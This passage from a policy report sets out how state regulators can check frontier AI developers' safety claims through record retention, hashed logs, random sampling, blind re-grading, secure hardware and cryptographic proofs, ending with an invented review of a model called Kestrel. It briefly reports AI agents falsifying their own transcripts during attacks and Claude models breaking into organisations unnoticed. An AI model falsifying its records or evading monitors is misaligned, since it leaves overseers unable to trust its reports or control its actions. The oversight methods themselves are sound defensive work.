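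This comparison works less well for AI because there are few large frontier developers. If all of them deleted their logs after 30 days, each could point to the others as proof that this was normal. Courts don't always accept that argument. In *T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although most tug companies didn't supply them. A state could avoid this argument by listing the records it expects a careful developer to keep.

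### How long developers should keep records

Two earlier bills, California's SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act, dealt with deletion directly. They would have required developers to record the tests behind their risk assessments in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. BillTrack50 describes the New York duty as a requirement to "retain records of their testing procedures". According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, developers would also have had to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol for as long as they deployed the model and for five years afterward.

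Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York's legislators dropped the duty to keep test records when they rewrote the RAISE Act. The five-year retention rule in the New York State Senate text now covers information that a developer redacts from documents it publishes, but not the test records behind a confidential summary.

Repeatability is a good standard for a test's procedure, but repeating a test may not reproduce the original results. A model's outputs vary from run to run, so a second set of 50 attempts might contain 2 successes or 5, and might not include the mistake an official wanted to see. The company may also have retired the model. Developers should therefore keep the trajectories from the original test and, for their most important tests, the checkpoint they tested.

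A period of "deployment plus five years" would also work badly for models that only staff use, because the laws don't count internal use as deployment. It would be better to start the period on the day staff stop using the model.

eCFR offers wording that a state could adopt almost unchanged. Companies that report under EPA's general chemical rules must keep, for three years, materials "sufficient to verify or reconstruct the values submitted in the report". For a summary that cites 3 successes in 50 attempts, this would mean the outcome of each attempt, the grading rules and the trajectories that the developer graded.

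Storage costs do not justify keeping less. If the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's larger search averaged one megabyte each, or roughly 250,000 tokens, they would fill 481 terabytes. At a typical cloud price of $23 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $11,000 a month, or $400,000 over three years.

Privacy and security are better reasons to limit retention. Logs of ordinary work contain employees' messages and may contain customers' data, and someone could steal a working exploit for as long as the company keeps it. A state could ask developers to keep the records behind a conclusion for three years after last use, and other monitoring logs for one year. One year would have been long enough for Anthropic to find the January incident. The developer should also have to suspend deletion as soon as it discovers a serious incident or the office asks about a record.

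### Records the developer relied on

Anything a developer relied on in its assessment should count as reasonably available. If its safety team rated the biological risk as low partly because of a contractor's report, the developer could not claim that the report was unavailable, because the team had already read it.

The office could also disregard a result if the developer can't produce the records behind it. The second company in the example could still report 3 successes in 50 attempts, but the office would find the conclusion unsupported. The company would then have a reason to keep the trajectories, because deleting them would mean losing some of its own evidence. The office could do this without imposing a fine or proving bad intent.

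If a rule covers only the evidence a team relied on, the team can leave an alarming report out of its assessment and truthfully say that it didn't rely on it. The rule should therefore cover everything that reached the people who made the judgment, whether or not they used it. Managers could still ask contractors to phone with bad news before writing anything down. A state could make that harder by requiring a written report from every outside test of catastrophic risk.

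### Cost, hazards and contracts

The main burden on developers is usually preparing records for outsiders. If each of the 50 trajectories in the hacking test is a million tokens long and takes about 50 hours to read, checking them all for dangerous material would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's work. Software can do some of the checking, but a company would reasonably want an expert to look at anything involving pathogens or unpatched flaws.

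A request for all the trajectories can therefore be unreasonable even if they are all stored on the developer's server. If officials read the originals in a secure room, the developer can skip most of the redaction. The office could also start with five trajectories chosen at random, which would cut the checking to 250 hours. That is still about six weeks of work, so the secure room is usually better for long runs.

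Federal courts have moved in a similar direction. Zapproved notes that a 2015 rule amendment emphasised "proportional" discovery, meaning that the effort should fit the needs of the case. For a state office, the main considerations would be how serious the risk is, how much the developer's conclusion depends on the record, and whether something cheaper would answer the same question. The developer's size matters too. A $50,000 request would cost any company that has to send a summary at most 0.01 percent of its yearly revenue.

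EPA's experience supports some of the industry's worries about vague standards. *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, a commentary on the PFAS rule, says the rule "poses a significant challenge to businesses" and notes that the amount of searching EPA expects varies from case to case. In November 2025, EPA proposed to exempt activities where manufacturers are "least likely to know or reasonably ascertain" the facts (EPA 2025). The agency had evidently come to think that some companies would struggle to find the information its rule required.

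AI developers are in a much easier position than most of those companies. An importer of jackets may not know what coating a foreign factory used ten years ago, whereas a frontier developer created its test logs itself, usually within the past few months. But the complaint about vagueness still applies, because a developer can't design its storage around a standard it learns only after a dispute. The office should therefore publish worked examples.

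An outside testing firm may own its notes under its contract, or use the same secret tasks on several companies' models, so it may not want to give the notes to the developer to pass on. EPA's arrangement for secret formulas would solve this problem. The developer would tell the office that the notes exist, and the testing firm would send them directly to the state.

Some existing contracts won't allow that. The office could require the developer to ask for permission under those contracts, report any refusal, and include a clause granting permission in new ones. Results from government testers may be classified, and the developer may then be able to say little more than that a test took place.

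EPA also lets a company cite an earlier filing instead of resubmitting a study, if the earlier filing included all the underlying data. Developers that report to three states would welcome this option, but it works for EPA because both filings go to the same agency. Cal OES could not use a reference to a New York filing unless New York agreed to share the filing.

### Five requests under each reading

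The table applies the four readings to five requests that an office might make.

| Request | Held | Obtainable | Expected | New work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A results table | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All trajectories from one test | Those the developer kept | Also any copies that contractors kept | Also an explanation for any that are missing | Also a repeat of the missing runs, if cheap |
| A contractor's red-team notes | Only if the developer has a copy | Yes, if the contractor can share them | Yes, or an explanation of why the contract doesn't allow it | Yes, or a new write-up by the contractor |
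| Deleted logs | No, unless a backup exists | Only if someone else has a copy | An explanation, if a careful developer would have kept them | Also an attempt to recover or reconstruct them |
| A new test run | No | No | No, but the developer may have to explain why it never ran an obvious test | Yes, if modest |

The results table is available under every reading, so a state that cares only about headline results can leave the phrase undefined. The choice of reading matters most for deleted logs and contractors' notes, because under the "held" reading a developer can avoid a request by deleting a file or leaving it with somebody else.

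The results of a test that nobody has run aren't "available" in any ordinary sense, and a developer could fairly complain that the office was using a rule about documents to order experiments. If a state wants the power to require new tests, its legislature should grant it openly and decide who designs the tests and who pays for them. But "available" should include new calculations from existing records. Counting how many of 47 failures were refusals might take an analyst an afternoon, and it would be odd to let a developer decline because nobody had counted them before.

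A workable definition could combine the "obtainable" reading for what developers must send with the "expected" reading for what they must explain:

Evidence is reasonably available if the people who made the assessment received it, if the developer holds it, or if the developer can get it by asking an affiliate, contractor or evaluator. Such evidence includes simple calculations from existing records but not new tests. A developer may withhold evidence if the burden of providing it clearly outweighs its value to the office, but must identify the source and estimate the burden. If a record on the office's retention list is missing, the developer must explain when and why it was lost.

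Under this wording, the developer in the hacking example would send its results table and provide the 30 surviving trajectories, probably in a reading room. It would explain what happened to the other 20 and ask the security firm to send its notes to the office. It would not have to rerun the test with an eight-hour limit, but until someone did, the office could reasonably decline to accept 6 percent as the model's real success rate.

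## How an office without access to the model can check claims

Even if a developer sends every record it reasonably has, some may be wrong, but an official can find many of the errors without running the model. Liu (2026) spent a few days reading the published files behind two public rankings of AI agents and found four errors without running a model, as reported in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. Three affected the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose maintainers reproduced all three within five weeks.

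The methods below run roughly from least to most work. An office with two engineers could use the first few on every summary and save the others for one or two conclusions each quarter.

### Tracing a claim to individual results

Tracing means following a number in the summary back to the attempts it came from. It takes about a day for one conclusion.

1. Pick a number, such as "3 successes in 50 attempts", and use the developer's index to find the evaluation result behind it.
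2. Check that the model version, dates and safeguards match those in the summary.
3. Open the item-level data, which should have one row for each attempt, and recount the successes.
4. Check that every row has a grade.
5. Follow two or three rows to their trajectories and see whether each run ended the way the row says.

The fourth step would have caught the worst error that Liu found. One of HAL's tests runs agents through a simulated airline help desk and calculates a grade only when a conversation formally ends. One general-purpose agent often closed its conversations in a way that the software didn't count as an ending, so the software graded only 51 percent of them and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the rest under the same rules, the agent's success rate rose from 30 to 43 percent, which tied it with a specialised agent that had been 13 points ahead.

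Liu recommends publishing the share of attempts that the software actually graded, and an office could ask for that number in every results table.

Tracing can also catch errors in reported effort. HAL's software counted some calls to the model twice, which exactly doubled the reported cost in 70 of 134 runs. One run that cost $74.99 was reported as $149.98. A developer that cited its spending as evidence of thorough elicitation could make the same mistake.

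Tracing won't catch records that are false but consistent with each other. It also can't show that a test was hard enough, so a developer with a very easy test and consistent records would pass.

### Comparing the summary with other sources

The office can next compare the summary with outside reports on the same model. This takes a day or two if the office keeps a running page for each model that lists the developer's claims beside the outside reports.

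Incident reports are the easiest to use because Cal OES already receives them. An official can compare each report with the summary for the same quarter to see whether the developer took the incident into account. The usual 15-day reporting deadline drops to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to PolicyRisk's summary of SB 53.

Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley, so a company that a model has broken into could tell Cal OES even if the developer doesn't. But the company has to notice the break-in first, and two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed.

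The summaries a developer sends to different states should agree about the same model. If a developer reports 12 internal deployments to New York and 9 to California, one of the offices should ask why. Confidentiality rules may stop the offices from sharing the summaries with each other, in which case they would need either the developer's consent or a change in the law.

Outside evaluators' findings are most useful when they conflict with the summary. Agreement is weaker evidence, since it may partly reflect the company's choice of what to show the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest.

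Employees can reveal what no other method here will, such as a test the developer left out of its index. But late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to a California Assembly analysis. Staff of an outside firm that built a hacking test would have to rely on other laws. From 2027, California's attorney general will publish a yearly summary of employees' reports, but it will be anonymous and aggregated, so it won't help anyone check a particular company's claim.

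An office that receives a tip should avoid exposing the source. If an employee mentions an abandoned test from May 14, the office could ask for the register of all tests started in April and May. The office should base its finding on the records, because the employee may have misunderstood what happened or seen only part of it.

### Lodging fingerprints of records

A developer that learns which runs interest the office could alter or delete them before sending anything. The office can detect this with digital fingerprints, called hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

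The procedure has four steps:

1. When a run ends, the developer's software calculates a hash of the trajectory and adds it to a numbered list.
2. Each day, the developer sends the office a hash of the whole list, which the office stores with the date.
3. When the office later asks for run 1,204, the developer sends the trajectory and the list.
4. The office recalculates both hashes. If they match, nobody has changed the trajectory or the list since that day.

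Once the developer has built the software, hashing the transcripts takes very few resources. Hashes for all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search would fill about 15 gigabytes. If the developer arranged the hashes in a tree, with each one combining the two below it, it could show that a transcript belongs to the set by sending 29 hashes instead of the full list.

A hash doesn't disclose what is in the file, so developers can't easily object on grounds of trade secrecy or security. But the contents of a very short file can be guessed. If a file contains only the word "success" or "failure", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding random characters to each file before hashing it prevents this. If the developer redacts part of a file, the file no longer matches its hash. The developer can hash each step of a run separately, so that officials can still check the steps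 it hasn't redacted.

Hashes protect records only from the day they are lodged, so lodging them on the day of the run, rather than with a summary three months later, removes three months in which the records could be changed. The three state laws don't require developers to lodge hashes at either time, but a developer could start voluntarily, and New York could probably require it by rule.

A hash can't show that a record was true to begin with. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own transcripts during their runs, and a hash calculated afterwards would have matched the false version. Liu found that 68 percent of the 2,334 airline records in HAL's archive listed actions by the grading software as if the agent had taken them. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the file showed the complete correct sequence of actions. To prevent this confusion, developers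 should label every recorded action with the program that performed it.

### Drawing a random sample

Once the list of runs is fixed, the office can choose some to read. Suppose a share *p* of trajectories has some problem, such as a wrong grade or an unreported attempt to break out of the test. The chance that *n* random samples all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with a run of failed attempts at a test, so the chance of finding at least one case is

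1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 0.5 percent of trajectories have the problem, a random sample of five, the minimum in the EU Code, has about a 2.5 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.995^5). For a 95 percent chance, the office needs a sample of about 600 trajectories (ln(0.05) / ln(0.995)).

| Share with the problem | Chance of finding one in 5 samples | In 50 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
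|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | almost 100% | 6 |
| 10% | 41% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 2,995 |

Small samples work well for finding common problems. In the hacking example, the time limit cut off 20 of the 47 failed runs in the middle of a working attack. An official who read five of the failed runs at random would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one that was cut off this way.

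The formula is correct only if readers always recognise the problem. If they recognise it three-quarters of the time, the office needs about 800 trajectories instead of 600. Reading 600 short trajectories at half an hour each takes 300 hours. If each trajectory is a million tokens long and takes 50 hours to read, the total is 30,000 hours, so software would have to do most of the reading.

An office can often find problems much more efficiently by sampling where they are likely. Suppose 2 percent of a developer's runs are hacking tests, and all the problems occur there. A problem that affects 0.5 percent of all runs then affects 25 percent of the hacking tests, and an office that checks 11 of those tests at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one case. The office should still check a few of the other runs, in case it is wrong about where the problems are.

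Officials can also pick runs deliberately, such as the longest ones or those that stopped just before the time limit. These runs are good for finding problems, but the office can't use them to estimate how common a problem is.

#### Why the list must come first

The developer should submit a hash of the complete numbered list of runs, including abandoned ones, before the office draws any numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 runs and 50 are embarrassing. If the developer compiles the list after hearing that the office wants a sample, it can leave those 50 out, and even a sample of 600 will include none of them. If it learns the chosen numbers before numbering the runs, it can give those numbers to harmless ones.

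The draw should use a random method that neither side controls, such as dice thrown on a video call, and it should happen only once. If 5 percent of runs have a problem, a sample of 60 has less than a 5 percent chance of including none of them. But a developer that could secretly repeat the draw 20 times would have about a 61 percent chance of getting at least one such sample. If a chosen run is missing, the office should record it as missing and not accept a substitute.

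A developer can still leave runs off a fixed list. To check for this, the office can compare the number of entries with a record the safety team doesn't produce, such as the log of the system that assigns computing time or a cloud provider's bill. The office should ask the developer to explain a large gap, though the comparison would probably miss a handful of hidden runs.

### Re-grading runs without seeing the scores

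Re-grading checks whether the developer graded its runs correctly. The people who re-grade the runs shouldn't know the original scores, because people tend to agree with a grade they have already seen.

1. The office mixes runs that the developer marked as successes with a random sample of those it marked as failures, and removes the marks.
2. Two readers grade each run separately, using the developer's written rules.
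3. They compare their grades and discuss any differences.
4. The office compares the agreed grades with the developer's and asks about each mismatch.

*Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of an automated data-analysis system, measured its graders against human judgments by precision and recall. Precision is the share of runs marked as successes that really were successes. Recall is the share of real successes that the grader marked as successes. For a dangerous skill, recall matters more. If a model succeeded five times and the grader marked three of those successes and no failures, precision is 100 percent but recall is 60 percent, and the developer has understated the danger.

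Worryingly large grading errors happen even in well-run tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples, including a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent on one set of tasks. They recommend logging the grader's input, rules and decision with the agent's answer. Without these, a reader who spots a wrong grade can't tell why it is wrong.

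Readers should also note why each failed run failed. Kirgis and colleagues report that errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures in some tests. A model that failed because its web browser kept crashing might succeed with a working one. Reading the instructions can reveal the opposite error, a score that overstates the model's ability. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one agent's standing instructions included real examples from the test, which the researchers discovered only after evaluating it.

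Re-grading with software needs care because the software may have changed since the developer used it. Liu used the official tools to re-grade old runs from a second set of customer service tests. On the airline tasks, newer criteria changed the results of 77 out of 800 runs, raising some and lowering others. On telephone support tasks, the program misidentified four files, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points without the program reporting an error. The office should use the same version as the developer and first test it on runs whose correct grades it already knows.

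Re-grading takes days or weeks, depending on how long the runs are. It can't correct a bad test, and readers who follow a bad grading rule will repeat the developer's mistake.

### Repeating a test on the released model

If the developer has released the model, the office can buy access like any other customer and repeat the test. The office or a contractor would use the developer's tasks, tools and limits, then compare the model's success rate with the one the developer reported. The computing is affordable even for a hard simulated attack, but an engineer has to set up the target network.

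The main difficulty is that the released model may not be the one the developer's staff use. Customers may get an older version, filters that block dangerous requests, and fewer tools. Charnock and colleagues warn that these filters can hide what a model can do, and that limits on how fast customers can use it may prevent evaluators from collecting enough data. The developer may also replace the version being tested before the office finishes its checks.

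A customer can't always tell when a safeguard has affected a result. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the June 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable said that the system would silently reduce the model's performance if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. An office that tested Fable's skill at AI research through a public account might have measured the weakened version without knowing it.

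A high score on the released model is much more informative than a low one. If the developer reported 3 successes in 50 and the office gets 15, the developer's figure is probably wrong, since the internal version is unlikely to be less capable. If the office gets none because the model refused, it learns almost nothing about internal use.

The terms of a public account may also forbid hacking tests. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would legally protect outside evaluators who test in good faith. A state office would be wise to get the developer's written permission before testing. If only the developer's staff use a model, the office can't repeat the test unless the developer gives someone access.

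### Secure hardware

With all of these methods, the office still has to trust the developer that a particular model produced a particular record. Engineers are working on ways to prove this. One uses chips with a protected area that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. The chip also uses a key from the manufacturer to sign a statement of what software it loaded. Outsiders can check this signature, a process called attestation.

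Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test models like this:

1. The auditor and the developer check the chip's signature.
2. The auditor sends in the encrypted test, and the developer sends in the encrypted model. Neither can see the other's files.
3. The chip runs the test and signs a statement that links hashes of the model and the test to the result.
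4. The system publishes the statement in a log that anyone can check.

The researchers tested it with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, on ordinary processors. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU), the kind that normally runs AI models. The protection slightly more than doubled the cost, while using ordinary processors instead of a GPU raised it about 22-fold. The team expected a version on secure GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

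Newer measurements are much better. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protected mode slowed well-configured systems by about 1 to 3 percent and badly configured ones by 30 to 40 percent. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but Nvidia has reported similar results. Asad and Grunseid didn't test whether the protection was secure or measure how long attestation takes.

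The security depends heavily on the chip. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 chips don't protect their main memory or the links between chips in this mode. The next generation encrypts both. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that protection against physical attacks is limited and that current systems generally don't suit the very largest models. Users also have to trust the manufacturer.

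Attestation would catch a developer that tested a weaker model and reported the result as another model's. It wouldn't reveal that the test was too easy. It also wouldn't show which model staff use, unless the developer ran its internal deployments on the same kind of hardware and gave the office those hashes too.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can serve a similar purpose without requiring the office to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. After a run, the developer generates a proof that a model with those weights produced a given output from a given input. The office can check the proof on an ordinary computer without having the weights.

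Producing the proofs takes far more computing than running the model, but the amount needed has fallen quickly. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times for GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a much faster system and describes FlashProve, a competing system from Anthropic. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) saves time by checking only part of the computation. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) also proposes spot checks.

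| System | What it proved | Measured cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 526 seconds on ordinary processors | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or 6.4 cents; proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | Solberg |
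| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens at a time | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU; 71 to 93 times as long as the model normally takes to read the text | Solberg and Song |
| Partial check | A sampled path through the network | Milliseconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |

Sable isn't ready for this use, even though six cents seems affordable for any developer. Its proofs leak a little information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token.

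Length is a bigger obstacle for safety tests. The longest sequence Solberg reports proving has 16,384 tokens, while AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt at its long simulated attack. Proving every step of such a run looks impractical for now, so a developer would have to prove randomly chosen parts.

Most of these systems also prove a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different answers each time. In Solberg's main test, the simplified model's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3 percent of the time. Over thousands of tokens, the two models could behave quite differently. A developer could run the safety test on the simplified version and prove that run, but staff would be using a somewhat different model.

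Song tries to avoid the problem by checking random pieces of the normal computation and allowing for rounding. The chance of catching a bad piece follows the same formula as the office's samples. With the default settings, though, a company could get almost half of the computation wrong and still pass. The check may still catch a company that has swapped the whole model for a cheaper one, which is its main aim. Song's largest full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

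The AViD participants thought that proving which version of a model is running was already feasible and commercially useful. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. A state office could sensibly use this kind of proof first to confirm that staff use the model the developer tested. Until it can do so, the office would probably do better to spend its budget on early hashes and random samples.

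### A worked review

Suppose a developer's summary for April to June states that Kestrel, a model staff use for programming and research, poses a low risk of carrying out a serious cyberattack. Kestrel and everything else in this example are invented. The developer gives three conclusions in support:

- Kestrel rarely breaks into a defended network. It succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts, or 2 percent, and the company's limit is 5 percent.
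- Monitoring covered every session in which Kestrel used tools.
- Kestrel attempted no cyberattack in any of those sessions.

On first reading, which takes half a day, an official notes that the overall claim could still hold with a high break-in rate if the monitoring worked well enough, but the summary doesn't give the rate at which the monitors catch attacks. The official also confirms that the company tested the same version that staff used and that it set the 5 percent limit in February, before the test began.

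#### The break-in rate

The official traces the 2 percent figure to a table with 200 rows, of which four are successes, 150 are failures and 46 have no grade. The developer's software had counted the ungraded rows as failures.

Two engineers then grade 90 runs without seeing the earlier marks: the 4 successes, the 46 ungraded runs and 40 failures chosen at random. Each engineer spends half an hour per run, so this takes 90 hours in total. They confirm the 4 successes, find 9 more among the ungraded runs, and find none among the 40 failures. The total is now 13 successes in 200 runs, or 6.5 percent.

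The developer accepts the new grades except for four, which it disputes because Kestrel used a password that the company's staff had left in the test network by mistake. Without those four successes, the rate would be 4.5 percent, just under the limit. The office notes that the grading rules count a break-in by any means and that real networks also contain forgotten passwords. It concludes that the records don't show a rate below 5 percent, although with 200 attempts the true rate could still be that low.

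The developer has also released Kestrel to customers, with a filter that blocks hacking. The office decides not to repeat the test on that version because the test would mostly measure the filter.

#### The monitoring

The developer filed hashes of its session lists every day, and the lists contain 310,000 sessions. The office rolls dice to pick 60 sessions and asks for the monitoring record of each. All 60 records exist, match their hashes and have the right times. If 5 percent of sessions had lacked monitoring, the office would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

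With the developer's consent, the office also compares the list of deployments with the one in the New York filing, and the two match. The office finds the conclusion supported but notes that the sample can't confirm the word "every".

#### Attacks during ordinary work

Before drawing another sample, the official works out what it could show. Reading 600 sessions at 15 minutes each would take 150 hours. If none contained an attack, the office could be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.5 percent. But up to about 1,550 of the 310,000 sessions could still contain attacks, and a single serious one would make the conclusion false.

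The office asks how well the monitors detect attacks that staff plant as tests, instead of using the sample. The developer last measured this on an older model. No incident report or employee has contradicted the conclusion, but that is only weak evidence for it, and the office finds the conclusion undetermined.

#### The finding

| Claim | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel rarely breaks into a defended network | Unsupported | 13 successes in 200, not 4 |
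| Monitoring covered every session with tools | Supported | All 60 sampled sessions had records |
| Kestrel attempted no cyberattack | Undetermined | No current detection rate |
| Overall risk is low | Undetermined | Depends on how well the monitors detect attacks |

The company hasn't shown that Kestrel rarely succeeds, and nobody yet knows whether its monitors would stop an attack, but the overall finding doesn't mean that the risk is high. With the next summary, the office asks for a new run of the hacking test, with the grading fixed, and a detection rate for Kestrel based on planted attacks.

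The review takes about 130 hours, or a little over three weeks for one engineer. The office doesn't refer the case to the attorney general, because the missing grades look like an accidental software fault, but it sends the developer the corrected count. If the company reports 2 percent again next quarter, it will find it hard to argue that it did so in good faith.
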